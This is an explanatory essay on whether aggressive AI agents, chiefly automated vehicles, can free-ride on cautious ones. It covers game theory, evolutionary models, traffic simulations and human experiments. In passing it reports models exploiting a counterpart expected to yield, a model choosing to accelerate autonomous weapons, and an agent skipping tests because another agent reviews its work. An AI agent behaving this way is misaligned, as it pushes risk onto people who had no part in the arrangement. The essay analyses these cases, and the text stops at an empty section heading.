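# Can aggressive AI agents free-ride on the caution of other AI agents?

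## What does it mean to free-ride on another agent's caution?

Free-riding on caution means benefiting from another agent's restraint without sharing the burden of it. It can arise wherever AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) interact with each other or with people, such as on roads, in negotiations and in shared computer systems. For example, two automated vehicles (AVs) from different makers might reach a merge at the same moment, one programmed to give way when in doubt and the other to push in. The yielding vehicle loses a few seconds, the other loses no time, and nobody gets hurt. If this happens at every merge for a year, the pushy vehicle maker's customers get quicker journeys because the cautious maker's customers are delayed.

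The yielding vehicle is a cautious agent, meaning one that accepts a disadvantage, such as delay, a worse deal or extra checking, to lower the risk of harm or conflict. The pushing vehicle is an aggressive agent, meaning one that presses its own advantage and leaves the other to avoid the harm. An agent's counterpart is the other party in the encounter, whether an AI, a person or a human-driven vehicle.

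Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe exactly what each side gains and loses. Engineers already model merging this way. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, treats a merge as a game between an AV that can yield or merge and a neighbour that can yield or accelerate. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. The payoffs here are made up, but their order is realistic enough, with a crash far worse than any delay. In each cell, the first number is vehicle A's payoff and the second is vehicle B's.

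| | B yields | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A pushes** | 2, 0 | −4, −4 |

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff against a given choice by the counterpart. If the other vehicle yields, the best response is to push, which brings 2 rather than 1. If the other vehicle pushes, the best response is to yield, which brings 0 rather than −4. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices, one for each side, that are best responses to each other, so neither side could do better by changing alone. The merge has two obvious equilibria, one where A pushes and B yields, and one where B pushes and A yields. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium because either vehicle could gain by pushing instead.

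In a third equilibrium, both vehicles choose at random. If the counterpart yields with probability *q*, the average payoff is 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) for pushing and *q* for yielding. These are equal at *q* = 0.8, so two vehicles that each yield 80% of the time have no reason to change, although they crash in one merge out of 25 and average only 0.8 each. In a game of the same type in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most of the language models tested initially yielded about 90% of the time, which was the random equilibrium for that game's payoffs. They yielded even more often, usually every time, once they received a score for how similar the other player was to them.

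Suppose B always yields and A knows it. A pushes and gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get if both yielded, while B gets 0 instead of 1. The total is 2 either way, so as long as B yields, A's pushing only shifts a unit from B to A. Such ties are common in this type of game. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for testing language models. In its merge-like scenarios, the sum of payoffs often fails to distinguish mutual restraint from one side giving in, but the worse-off party's payoff does distinguish them.

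The table captures the conflict of interest but simplifies a real merge. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, point out that real choices of this kind take time and are only roughly simultaneous, so each side can react to what the other has started to do. The merging AV also has to guess how willing the drivers on the main lane are to yield, which *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats as a central difficulty of on-ramp merging.

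### Chicken and its neighbours

The merge is a game of Chicken, also known as hawk–dove. Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other until one swerves. Game theorists define Chicken and two related games by the order of four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a party that pushes while the other holds back. R, the reward, goes to each when both hold back. P, the punishment, goes to each when both push. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a party that holds back alone. At the merge, T = 2, R = 1, S = 0 and P = −4.

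| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria without randomising | Example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One pushes, the other yields | Two AVs at a merge |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both push | Assistants that hoard restaurant bookings |
| Stag Hunt | R highest, S lowest | Both hold back, or neither does | Agents that verify each other's messages |

In the booking example, from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If hoarding tables is better for each user whatever the other assistants do, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every assistant hoards and every user ends up with less choice than if none had.

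As an example of the Stag Hunt, suppose two companies' software agents can each check every incoming message for forgery before acting on it. When both check, both get their best result. An agent that checks alone is delayed and gets little protection. Neither agent gains by exploiting the other's caution, but each may still skip the checks because it doubts that the other will do them.

Leibo and colleagues sort the three games by two motives for aggression, greed and fear. Greed is present when T exceeds R, so that an agent does better by exploiting a restrained partner than by showing restraint too. Fear is present when P exceeds S, so that an agent does better when both are aggressive than when it alone holds back. Chicken has only greed, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. When Cobben and colleagues had 15 language models, now a generation or more old, play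 against copies of themselves, both sides cooperated in 77% of the Chicken scenarios but only 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, probably because the disastrous result of mutual aggression in Chicken deterred them.

It matters a lot to a cautious agent whether S is above or below P. At the merge, S is above P, since yielding to an aggressor brings 0, much better than −4. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, S is below P, so the restrained party ends up worse off than if nobody had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses Philip Pettit's term "foul-dealer" for an agent that profits in this way. Unlike the pushy AV, a state that builds autonomous weapons while its rival keeps to a limit may well be a foul-dealer. In a *GT-HarmBench* scenario of this kind, a defence minister has to choose between limiting such weapons and accelerating. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate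 and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. If the two had advised opposite sides, the restrained side would have got its worst outcome.

Changing the cost of a precaution can also change which game describes it. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) model AI researchers who choose whether to comply with an ethical norm. Complying costs a share *c* of a researcher's resources. If too few in a group comply, everyone in the group loses a share *m* with probability *r*. A researcher whose compliance would bring the group up to the required number therefore gains from complying only if *r* × *m* is greater than *c*. In some settings of the model, the only stable outcome is that nobody complies, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Other settings add a second stable outcome, in which researchers who comply coexist with researchers who free-ride. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that cooperation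 is most likely in small groups, when complying costs little and people see a high risk of failure.

### Two ways to free-ride

An agent can take the concession a restrained counterpart makes, such as the right of way at a merge or a better price from a seller that would rather settle than argue. This depends on expecting the other side to give in, which can be dangerous when both sides expect it. When Cobben and colleagues added contracts or an exchange of messages to their Chicken scenarios, models that learned the other party would swerve often went straight. Mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

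An agent can also take less care because its counterpart takes more. A driver may watch the road less closely among vehicles that reliably brake, and a coding agent may skip its tests because another agent reviews the result. If two agents check each payment and each independently catches nine errors in ten, one error in a hundred gets past both. If one of them stops checking, one in ten gets through, and the loss may fall on a customer who had no part in the arrangement. So reduced care can increase the total harm, whereas a concession at the merge only moves a benefit from one vehicle to the other. Whether people and machines actually relax like this has to be tested by experiment.

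Philosophers would more readily call the second practice free-riding than the first. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* requires a good that a group produces together and that some members enjoy without contributing. Safety from joint checking fits that well. The entry explicitly excludes Chicken because it involves no collective production. That seems a little strict for the merge, where one vehicle's yielding spares both a crash and each would rather the other yielded. Still, the exclusion is a fair warning that calling the merge "free-riding" makes it sound more like fare-dodging than it is.

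### The safety floor and the concession

The word "yield" in the table covers two different acts. Suppose the cautious AV has the right of way and another vehicle edges in. Braking in time to avoid a collision is part of the safety floor, the precautions an agent keeps whatever its counterpart does. Letting the other vehicle in when there was room and time to go first is a concession, something the agent gives up beyond what the floor requires. Similarly, a purchasing agent should check that a payment goes to the right account no matter who is selling, but it makes a concession if it accepts a higher price than it needed to.

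The floor of caution should not depend on the counterpart's conduct or identity, largely because of the payoffs in the table. Once the other vehicle has committed to pushing in, braking brings 0 and holding course brings −4. An AV that refused to brake for aggressive vehicles would hurt itself as badly as it hurt them, along with passengers and bystanders whose losses the table omits. It would also have to judge within a fraction of a second whether the other vehicle was aggressive, and a mistake could be fatal.

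An agent that withholds a concession from the wrong counterpart, by contrast, loses a few seconds or perhaps a sale, and it can usually make up for the error next time. An agent that concedes to everyone who pushes rewards pushing, because the pusher gets a payoff of 2 per merge instead of 1. This is at least some reason to make concessions conditional, but how strong a reason depends on whether the agent can tell counterparts apart and on what its refusal would provoke.

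Unconditional caution, meaning the same restraint towards every counterpart, often mixes the floor with concessions. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, note that developers commonly program AVs to yield to pedestrians in every case. Stopping for someone in the vehicle's path is part of the floor, but waiting for anyone on the kerb who might step out is a concession. Pedestrians can learn to exploit that concession every time, until the vehicle makes no progress, which roboticists call the Freezing Robot Problem. Using a real AV and human subjects, Soni and Fox tried to remedy this with a credible threat of either a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. Even a very small collision risk gives up part of the floor, but coming close need not, provided the vehicle can still stop.

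The distinction between a floor and a concession does not fully hold, because a counterpart that knows about the floor can exploit it. It can push in, rely on the other vehicle's brakes, and collect the payoff of 2 whether or not the cautious vehicle meant to concede. An AV can refuse to concede only while it still has room to stop, by keeping its place in the lane and signalling early. After that it has to brake, so an aggressor bold enough to wait until then still wins.

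### Going first without taking advantage

An agent can often benefit from another's restraint without abusing it. When two vehicles merge, one has to go first, and it benefits from the other's waiting. The yielding vehicle also does better than if both had pushed ahead, since it gets 0 instead of −4. If a traffic light or a right-of-way rule decides who goes first, and each vehicle gets its turn equally often over many merges, each averages 1. That matches the payoff from mutual yielding and exceeds the 0.8 from random choice. The vehicle that goes first under such a rule is not abusing the other's restraint, because it would yield if the roles were reversed.

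According to the encyclopedia's article on free riders, the common view is that free-riding is wrong because the free rider unfairly takes a privilege that it relies on others not to take. "Always push" fits this description. It benefits a vehicle only while others yield, and if every maker adopted it, each vehicle in a contested merge would end at −4. By contrast, "Go first when the rule says so" still works if every maker adopts it. An observer can learn little about a vehicle's policy from a single merge, because either policy can produce the same move.

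Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that, for learning agents, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies and usually come in degrees. They trained agents to collect apples in a simple computer game where each could also fire a beam that temporarily removed its rival. Nobody programmed the agents to be aggressive, but they learned to fire more often where apples were scarce. The researchers had to choose how much firing would make an agent count as a defector.

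Some behavior that looks aggressive is not self-interested. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. When the two models drove together in simulation, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking the emergency vehicle, and each followed a rule that works well enough when everyone else follows it too.

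## When does aggression pay against cautious agents?

In a single merge, an aggressive vehicle gains if the other vehicle yields. Over thousands of merges, it gains only if enough of the other vehicles yield, and that number can change as makers and users notice what works. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread or vanish in a population that copies successful ones. The field grew out of the question of why animals usually settle fights within their own species without serious injury. Biologists often explained this restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory and computer simulations to show that it also benefits the individual animal. If restraint can benefit the individual that shows it, cautious AI agents may be less exposed to aggressive ones than they seem.

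### The hawk–dove game

Two animals meet over a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats as soon as the other fights. Two doves share the prize and get *V*/2 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets *V*, and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses *C*. Each has an even chance of winning, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2, as in the payoff matrix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, the payoffs are 1, 2, 0 and −4, the same as in the merge table, where the pushing vehicle is the hawk and *C* is the loss from a crash.

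Now suppose that a great many vehicles meet in random pairs and that a share *h* of them push. A pusher meets another pusher with probability *h* and a yielder with probability 1 − *h*, so it averages

*h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V*.

A yielder gets nothing from pushers and *V*/2 from other yielders, so it averages

(1 − *h*)*V*/2.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of pushing:

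(*V* − *hC*)/2.

This is positive while *h* is below *V*/*C* and negative above it. When pushers are rare, others gain by copying them, but when pushers are too common, they crash into each other so often that yielding works better. The population therefore settles at *h* = *V*/*C*, the share that *Evolutionary games* (2018) also gives. For the merge, that is 20%. Pushers and yielders then both average 0.8, and 4% of encounters end in a crash. These figures are the same as in the random equilibrium, where every vehicle pushes one time in five.

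Aggressive agents do better than cautious ones at first, but in the long run the two do equally well. The first agent to push gets 2 per merge, while everyone else gets almost exactly 1. The advantage halves when 10% of agents push and disappears at 20%. Everyone, including the pushers, then gets 0.8 per merge, down from 1 before anyone pushed.

### When some agents always yield

That calculation assumes every vehicle can change its strategy, but a maker may program its AVs to yield every time, or a regulator may require it. Let *a* be the share of all vehicles that always yield. The rest are adaptive agents, which shift towards whichever strategy has had the highest payoff, through learning, imitation or replacement.

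The advantage of pushing still depends only on the total share of pushers. Adaptive agents therefore keep switching to pushing until that share is back at *V*/*C*, which requires a share (*V*/*C*)/(1 − *a*) of them to push. If half of all vehicles always yield, 40% of the adaptive ones end up pushing, and there are as many crashes as before. Pushing remains better than yielding only if *a* exceeds 1 − *V*/*C*, here 80%. The adaptive agents then make up less than 20% of the population, too few to bring the share of pushers back to *V*/*C* even if they all push.

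| Vehicles that always yield | Adaptive vehicles that push | Encounters that end in a clash | Average payoff of a pusher | Average payoff of a yielder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 40% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 100% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 100% | 1% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 100% | 0.01% | 1.94 | 0.99 |

At 90%, the pushers get over 50% more than the yielders, and this advantage can last indefinitely. Lasting exploitation in this model therefore requires caution to be common and the cautious vehicles to be unable to change. But their caution also cuts clashes from 4% of encounters to 1%, and the exploited vehicles get 0.9, more than the 0.8 they would get if every vehicle adapted by copying whatever works best.

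Below 80%, fixed caution doesn't prevent any crashes, because adaptive vehicles use up all the room it creates. But it doesn't leave the cautious vehicles worse off than the rest.

*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) reports a similar result from simulations. Up to half of the 10,000 agents were "zealots" that always cooperated, and the others copied one another according to payoff. In the hawk–dove game, the more zealots there were, the less the ordinary agents cooperated, because defectors exploited the zealots.

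Whether caution stays common may depend on whether one maker or many run the cautious vehicles. Suppose that a single maker runs all of the 90% that yield, and considers making one vehicle push. When that vehicle meets another of the maker's own, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, so the maker breaks even. When it meets one of the 10% that push, it gets −4 instead of 0. The maker would therefore lose 0.4 per merge on average. If many small makers ran the 90%, each would gain about 0.5 per merge from the same change, since nearly all the losses would fall on other makers' customers. *Altruism in groups* (2014) reports a related result for a hawk–dove game with *V* = 2 and *C* = 3 in a population of two groups. As one group grew, its members met each other more often and played less aggressively.

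### The Prisoner's Dilemma is harsher

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating, however many others defect. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + *r* and the cooperator gets −*r*. When a share *c* of the population cooperates, a defector averages *c*(1 + *r*) and a cooperator averages *c* − (1 − *c*)*r*. The defector's average is higher by *r*, whatever *c* is.

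Agents that always cooperate therefore earn less than defectors, whether they make up 1% of the population or 99%. With *r* = 0.1 and 90% fixed cooperators, the adaptive agents all defect and earn 0.99 each, while the cooperators earn 0.89. Si and colleagues added bots that cooperated about 90% of the time to a simulated population of 500, with bots making up as much as half of the total. The other players still ended up defecting when they closely copied whoever earned most.

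Outcomes are far better in the Stag Hunt, where each side prefers restraint if the other shows it too. In Cardillo and Masuda's simulations, cooperation among the ordinary agents jumped from almost none to complete once about 15% of the population were zealots, agents that always cooperate. A few software companies that insist on checking every message for forgery might similarly lead the rest to do the same, if companies are better off checking once others check. How much unconditional caution to build into an agent therefore depends on which game it will mostly be playing.

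### How far to trust the hawk–dove result

Real agents meet some agents more often than others. Vehicles meet others on the same commute, and trading agents return to the same suppliers. Cardillo and Masuda also ran hawk–dove on networks of 1,000 agents in which each agent played only with its neighbours. More zealots still meant more exploitation, even where a few agents had far more neighbours than the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, such hubs changed the outcome, and cooperation rose markedly once zealots exceeded about a quarter of the population.

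Fixed cooperators can even reduce cooperation among other agents when agents keep the same neighbours. On a grid where each player meets only the eight around it, cooperators can form clusters and support one another if the temptation to defect is small. When Si and colleagues scattered mostly cooperative bots over such a grid, cooperation among the other players fell, perhaps because defectors next to a bot always had somebody to exploit. But the bots increased cooperation in a version where each player chose each move at random, with its own probability of cooperating.

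The assumption of equal stakes is more serious. An agent gains by pushing whenever the share of pushers is below its own *V*/*C*. Suppose 30% of vehicles are lorries, with a *C* of only 5, and the rest are cars, with a *C* of 10. Lorries gain by pushing while fewer than 40% of vehicles push, and cars only while fewer than 20% do. The population settles with every lorry pushing and every car yielding. Lorries then average 0.95 and cars 0.7. Every car is free to push, but it would do worse if it did. So exploitation can last even when every agent can adapt, provided that clashes hurt one side less. The same would be true of an AI agent whose owner can leave the losses from a failed deal or a damaged system to somebody else.

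The safety floor also affects the stakes. If both vehicles in a contested merge push but still brake in time, *C* is the loss from a stand-off rather than a crash. If *C* falls from 10 to 4, half of the vehicles push and a quarter of all merges end in a clash. The average loss per encounter, *h*²*C* or *V*²/*C*, then rises from 0.4 to 1. If *C* falls below *V*, pushing is the better choice whatever share of vehicles push, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The floor can therefore lead to more clashes and a greater total loss. It may still be worth having, because the calculation assumes that agents without it would push no more often than the danger warrants, and agents that learn from experience may well push more.

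How closely the share of pushers approaches *V*/*C* depends on whether those deciding which behavior to copy can see the rare crashes as well as the frequent gains. If the loss from a crash is a more realistic 20,000 instead of 10, the stable share of pushers is 0.01%. A vehicle that pushes at ten merges a day would then meet another pusher about once in three years. Until it does, its record shows only gains, so other owners have good reason to copy it. A maker that pooled the records of 10,000 such vehicles would see about ten crashes a day and draw a different conclusion.

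Agents may also copy others with little regard to payoffs. When Cardillo and Masuda made their agents less sensitive to differences in payoff, the hawk–dove result reversed, and more zealots led to more cooperation among the others. Si and colleagues found that their bots also raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when imitation was nearly random. An agent that copies almost anybody will often copy a cautious one if there are many of them. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012) found that a small fraction of committed cooperators could lead other players to cooperate. These results are encouraging where habit or fashion decides what people adopt, but probably less so in a market where buyers compare journey times.

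### What selects an AI agent

People and training methods favour some AI agents over others, even though agents don't breed. Hammond and colleagues call these forces selection pressures. The most obvious at present is training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its score. After release, developers, users and regulators add further pressure when they copy, use or ban models. A user may drop a negotiating assistant that gets worse prices, and a taxi company may switch to autonomous vehicles that finish more trips. A population of agents can therefore adapt even if the individual programs never learn, because customers can switch between them.

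AI agents can also adapt much faster than animals, as Hammond and colleagues point out, because developers can update a model's parameters, rewrite its software or change its instructions. If the maker of a cautious AV needs a year of testing to change how it merges, the AV's behavior is fixed for that year, and a competitor that updates every week can profit from it in the meantime. A company can therefore earn a great deal before the population settles at the stable share.

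In *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Lu, Tian and Lin, 2025), the simulated AVs themselves adapt in this way, by either imitating past decisions that scored well or trying new ones. The score combines speed, distance from other vehicles and a penalty based on past collisions, so a designer can make restraint succeed by choosing what to reward. Something similar may explain why some companies stay cautious when aggression looks profitable. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* suggests that apparent zealots may be maximising a different payoff. An AV maker that fears lawsuits or a ban, for example, may give more weight to a crash than its rivals do.

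Hammond and colleagues warn that selection on relative performance could favour aggression and spite, since one agent's loss then becomes another's gain. If a developer scores each vehicle in the merge by its own payoff minus its counterpart's, pushing against a yielder scores 2 and yielding to a pusher scores −2. Mutual yielding scores 0, but so does a crash, because both vehicles lose the same amount. Pushing is then the best response whether the other vehicle pushes or yields, and the risk of a crash, which had kept aggression down to 20%, no longer deters it. Ranking each vehicle against all the others would distort incentives less, since a crash would still lower both vehicles' scores relative to the rest.

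Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes as evidence that models respond differently to selection. Populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. The Claude populations kept cooperating at around 80–90%. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini fluctuated and was often below 60%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking means little now. Each population also consisted of a single kind of model, so the experiment didn't test whether the cooperative agents would have held out against less cooperative rivals.

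### Aggression in simulated traffic

Traffic researchers have looked for these games in models of whole roads. Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, simulated a two-lane circular road with two kinds of driver. Cooperators always stayed in their lane, and defectors changed lanes to get ahead. A driver's payoff was average speed, and society's payoff was traffic flow.

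On a nearly empty road, lane changing made almost no difference because most vehicles could drive at full speed anyway. In a heavy jam, changing lanes helped everybody by filling gaps. The Prisoner's Dilemma appeared only at medium densities, most clearly at about a fifth of the maximum density. There, lane changers were always faster than lane keepers, but traffic flowed best if everyone kept to their lane. Dense traffic can move quickly if nothing disturbs it, but frequent lane changes made it collapse into a jam. Even within the medium range, the dilemma disappeared at some densities, where more lane changing was better for everyone.

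Simão and Wardil (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*. Overtaking sometimes increased the road's capacity, but near the onset of congestion it could harm everyone, mainly because overtaking cars braked abruptly when they returned to their lane. In *Dangerous drivers foster social dilemma structures hidden behind a traffic flow*, the defectors ignored the rules on speed and lane changing, and again produced Prisoner's Dilemmas and heavy jams in dense traffic.

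The other drivers can do little to resist in any of these models. In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures*, Iwamura and Tanimoto let drivers hamper each other's lane changes and found either Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the state of the traffic. That fits the theory, because Chicken requires that both agents be harmed when neither yields. Such games may be less common on real roads, where Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, found few dilemmas and hardly any Chicken.

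The gain from aggression may also be small. In *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025), an aggressive driver changed lanes 12 times in 500 seconds, versus 3 for an ordinary driver, but was less than 2% faster. The aggressive driver also caused the ordinary one to change lanes more often. If 2% is typical, a cautious AV loses very little speed by staying in its lane.

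Vehicles have more to compete over when their paths cross. In *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave simulated AVs an aggressiveness setting, *κ*, between 0 and 1. Each vehicle minimises (1 − *κ*) times a safety penalty plus *κ* times a penalty for driving below the maximum speed. In one test, three AVs turned left at an intersection without traffic lights, and the paths of the second and third crossed that of the first. The study measured time to collision, defined for crossing paths as the time gap between the vehicles' predicted arrivals at the point where the paths meet. The table gives the smallest gap between the first and second AV, in the version where the vehicle closer in time to that point decides first.

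| Setting of first AV | Setting of second AV | Setting of third AV | Smallest gap, first and second AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 46.58 s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.82 s |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.43 s |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 s |

Raising the first AV's aggressiveness from 0.5 to 0.8 made it considerably faster, while the speeds of the other two hardly changed. When the second AV's aggressiveness was also set to 0.9, both drove fast and came within 0.80 seconds of each other. Hang and colleagues conclude that safety declines as aggressiveness rises. But their figures suggest something closer to a game of Chicken, since the gap was wider with one aggressive AV among moderate ones than with three moderate ones, presumably because the aggressive AV was out of the way sooner.

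In a further test with five AVs, a vehicle set to 0.85 merged ahead of one set to 0.5, which slowed down for it. When Hang and colleagues lowered the merging vehicle to 0.2 and raised the other to 0.9, the merging vehicle slowed down instead and stayed behind a slower car.

These few runs used fixed starting positions and settings the researchers chose by hand, so they can't show which settings owners would pick, but they do show why an owner might pick badly. An owner who tried 0.8 among moderate vehicles would see a faster journey and a wider safety margin, and would find out about the 0.80 seconds only after other owners had made the same choice.

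## Do road users take advantage of cautious automated vehicles?

Most of the drivers an automated vehicle (AV) meets today are human, and they may learn to push in front of AVs if AVs give way more readily than other traffic. Some people have said they would, and in laboratory games many Americans treated a cooperative machine worse than a cooperative person. But in thousands of lane changes recorded on American roads, drivers treated AVs at least as considerately as they treated each other.

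### What people say, and what they do for money

Drivers were already considering whether they could take advantage of cautious AVs when hardly any of them had encountered one. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Tennant, Howard and colleagues, 2016) reports on a study by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, which combined six focus groups in four European countries with a survey of about 12,000 drivers in 11. One British participant reasoned that AVs would always stop, so "you're going to mug them right off" and drive round them. Another expected to be "overwhelmed by niceness", and some thought that people might begin to drive more politely.

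In the survey, a quarter of drivers admitted that they at least sometimes force their way into a merging queue. Of these, 64% were in the half of the sample that was more open to AVs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if forcing in and openness to AVs were unrelated. Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may see AVs as easier to deal with than people. But the link could also arise because sociable drivers enjoy negotiating with people and feel less comfortable with machines.

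*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested behavior rather than opinions. Participants played one round of a game online, with either another person or an AI agent, and earned two cents a point. They knew which kind of co-player they had, and the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game. The study used the three games already described and a Trust game. In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player.

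| Game (participants) | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player (403 in both roles) | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (201) | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken (204) | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt (205) | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

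People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they returned less of it. The clearest evidence comes from the Trust game, where the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain why only 34% repaid the AI. A wish to beat machines doesn't explain much either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of them but earns fewer points than by cooperating, and in that game participants' treatment of people and AI did not differ significantly. Participants also reported feeling guilty after exploiting a person but not after exploiting an AI.

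The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are weaker than for the Trust game. Each shows a gap of 13 percentage points between groups of about 100 people. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference in only one direction. This is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but both gaps would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-tailed test. They also repeated the Trust and Chicken games with a different introduction to the AI. According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), the pattern held across nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants.

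I would hesitate to read the Chicken result as a forecast for roads, mainly because of its payoffs.

If both players yielded, each got 70 points. A player who pushed against a yielder got 100 and left the other with 20, and if both pushed, neither got anything. Against a co-player who yields 69% of the time, pushing averages 69 points and yielding about 54. So pushing was more profitable against people as well, and yielders earned about 29 cents less on average. A player in a "crash" got only 20 points less than one who yielded to a pusher. At the merge in the earlier table, by contrast, pushing is the better choice only if the counterpart yields more than 80% of the time. The game measures how readily people take a small profit at a machine's expense, but not how much danger they would accept to get it.

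The AI in these games also had no passenger. Participants read that the AI was aware of the points both sides could earn, but they read nothing about a person who would be worse off if it lost. Someone who cuts off an occupied robotaxi delays its passenger, and might feel guilty about that.

People may not exploit machines in every country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American participants in the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers had predicted that the Japanese would exploit AI too, though perhaps less. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players repaid an AI, compared with 34% of Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese cooperated with people 41% of the time and with AI 42% of the time. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI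 rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

A weaker form of the effect may still exist in Japan, since 66% of second players there repaid a person and a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. The researchers also didn't test Chicken, the game most like a merge, in Japan. Still, the contrast with the United States is large enough to suggest that an AV could concede more in Tokyo than in Phoenix without being exploited.

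### Choices in driving scenes

*Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey that asked drivers what they would do when they met an aggressive or a conservative vehicle, which was either automated or human-driven. Some scenarios were games of Chicken. Others were public goods games, in which everyone benefits if drivers hold back but each driver is tempted to leave that to the rest. The researchers also varied the time pressure on drivers.

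Drivers defected more against conservative vehicles. The vehicle's driving style mattered most when the vehicle was automated and when the scene was a game of Chicken. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since in Chicken a conservative style is a sign that pushing ahead will work. A typical public goods game is more like a Prisoner's Dilemma than Chicken, and respondents defected more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma scenes.

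Whether the other vehicle was automated mattered less than one might expect from the laboratory games. Only drivers with a moderate style defected more against AVs than against human-driven vehicles, so cautious human drivers probably face much of the same behaviour. *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles* (Zhang, Ling and Awad, 2023), an earlier version of the survey, found that aggressive drivers and drivers in a hurry were more likely to choose aggressive actions.

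Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, used a driving simulator rather than a questionnaire and again found that people were more likely to exploit conservative AVs. When the two vehicles were travelling in parallel, people facing an aggressive AV behaved more passively, but their manoeuvres were riskier, with a shorter time to collision. When the vehicles met head-on, drivers more often insisted on their right of way. An AV maker could therefore make its cars more aggressive so that they get their way more often in parallel encounters, but they could also have more near misses.

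Participants in questionnaire and simulator studies can take advantage of a cautious vehicle without risking injury. The researchers may also have made the vehicle's driving style obvious, whereas a driver in real traffic has only a few seconds to judge whether a nearby car is cautious. These studies are good evidence that people notice and respond to caution, but poor evidence of how often they do so in everyday traffic.

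### 7,636 real lane changes

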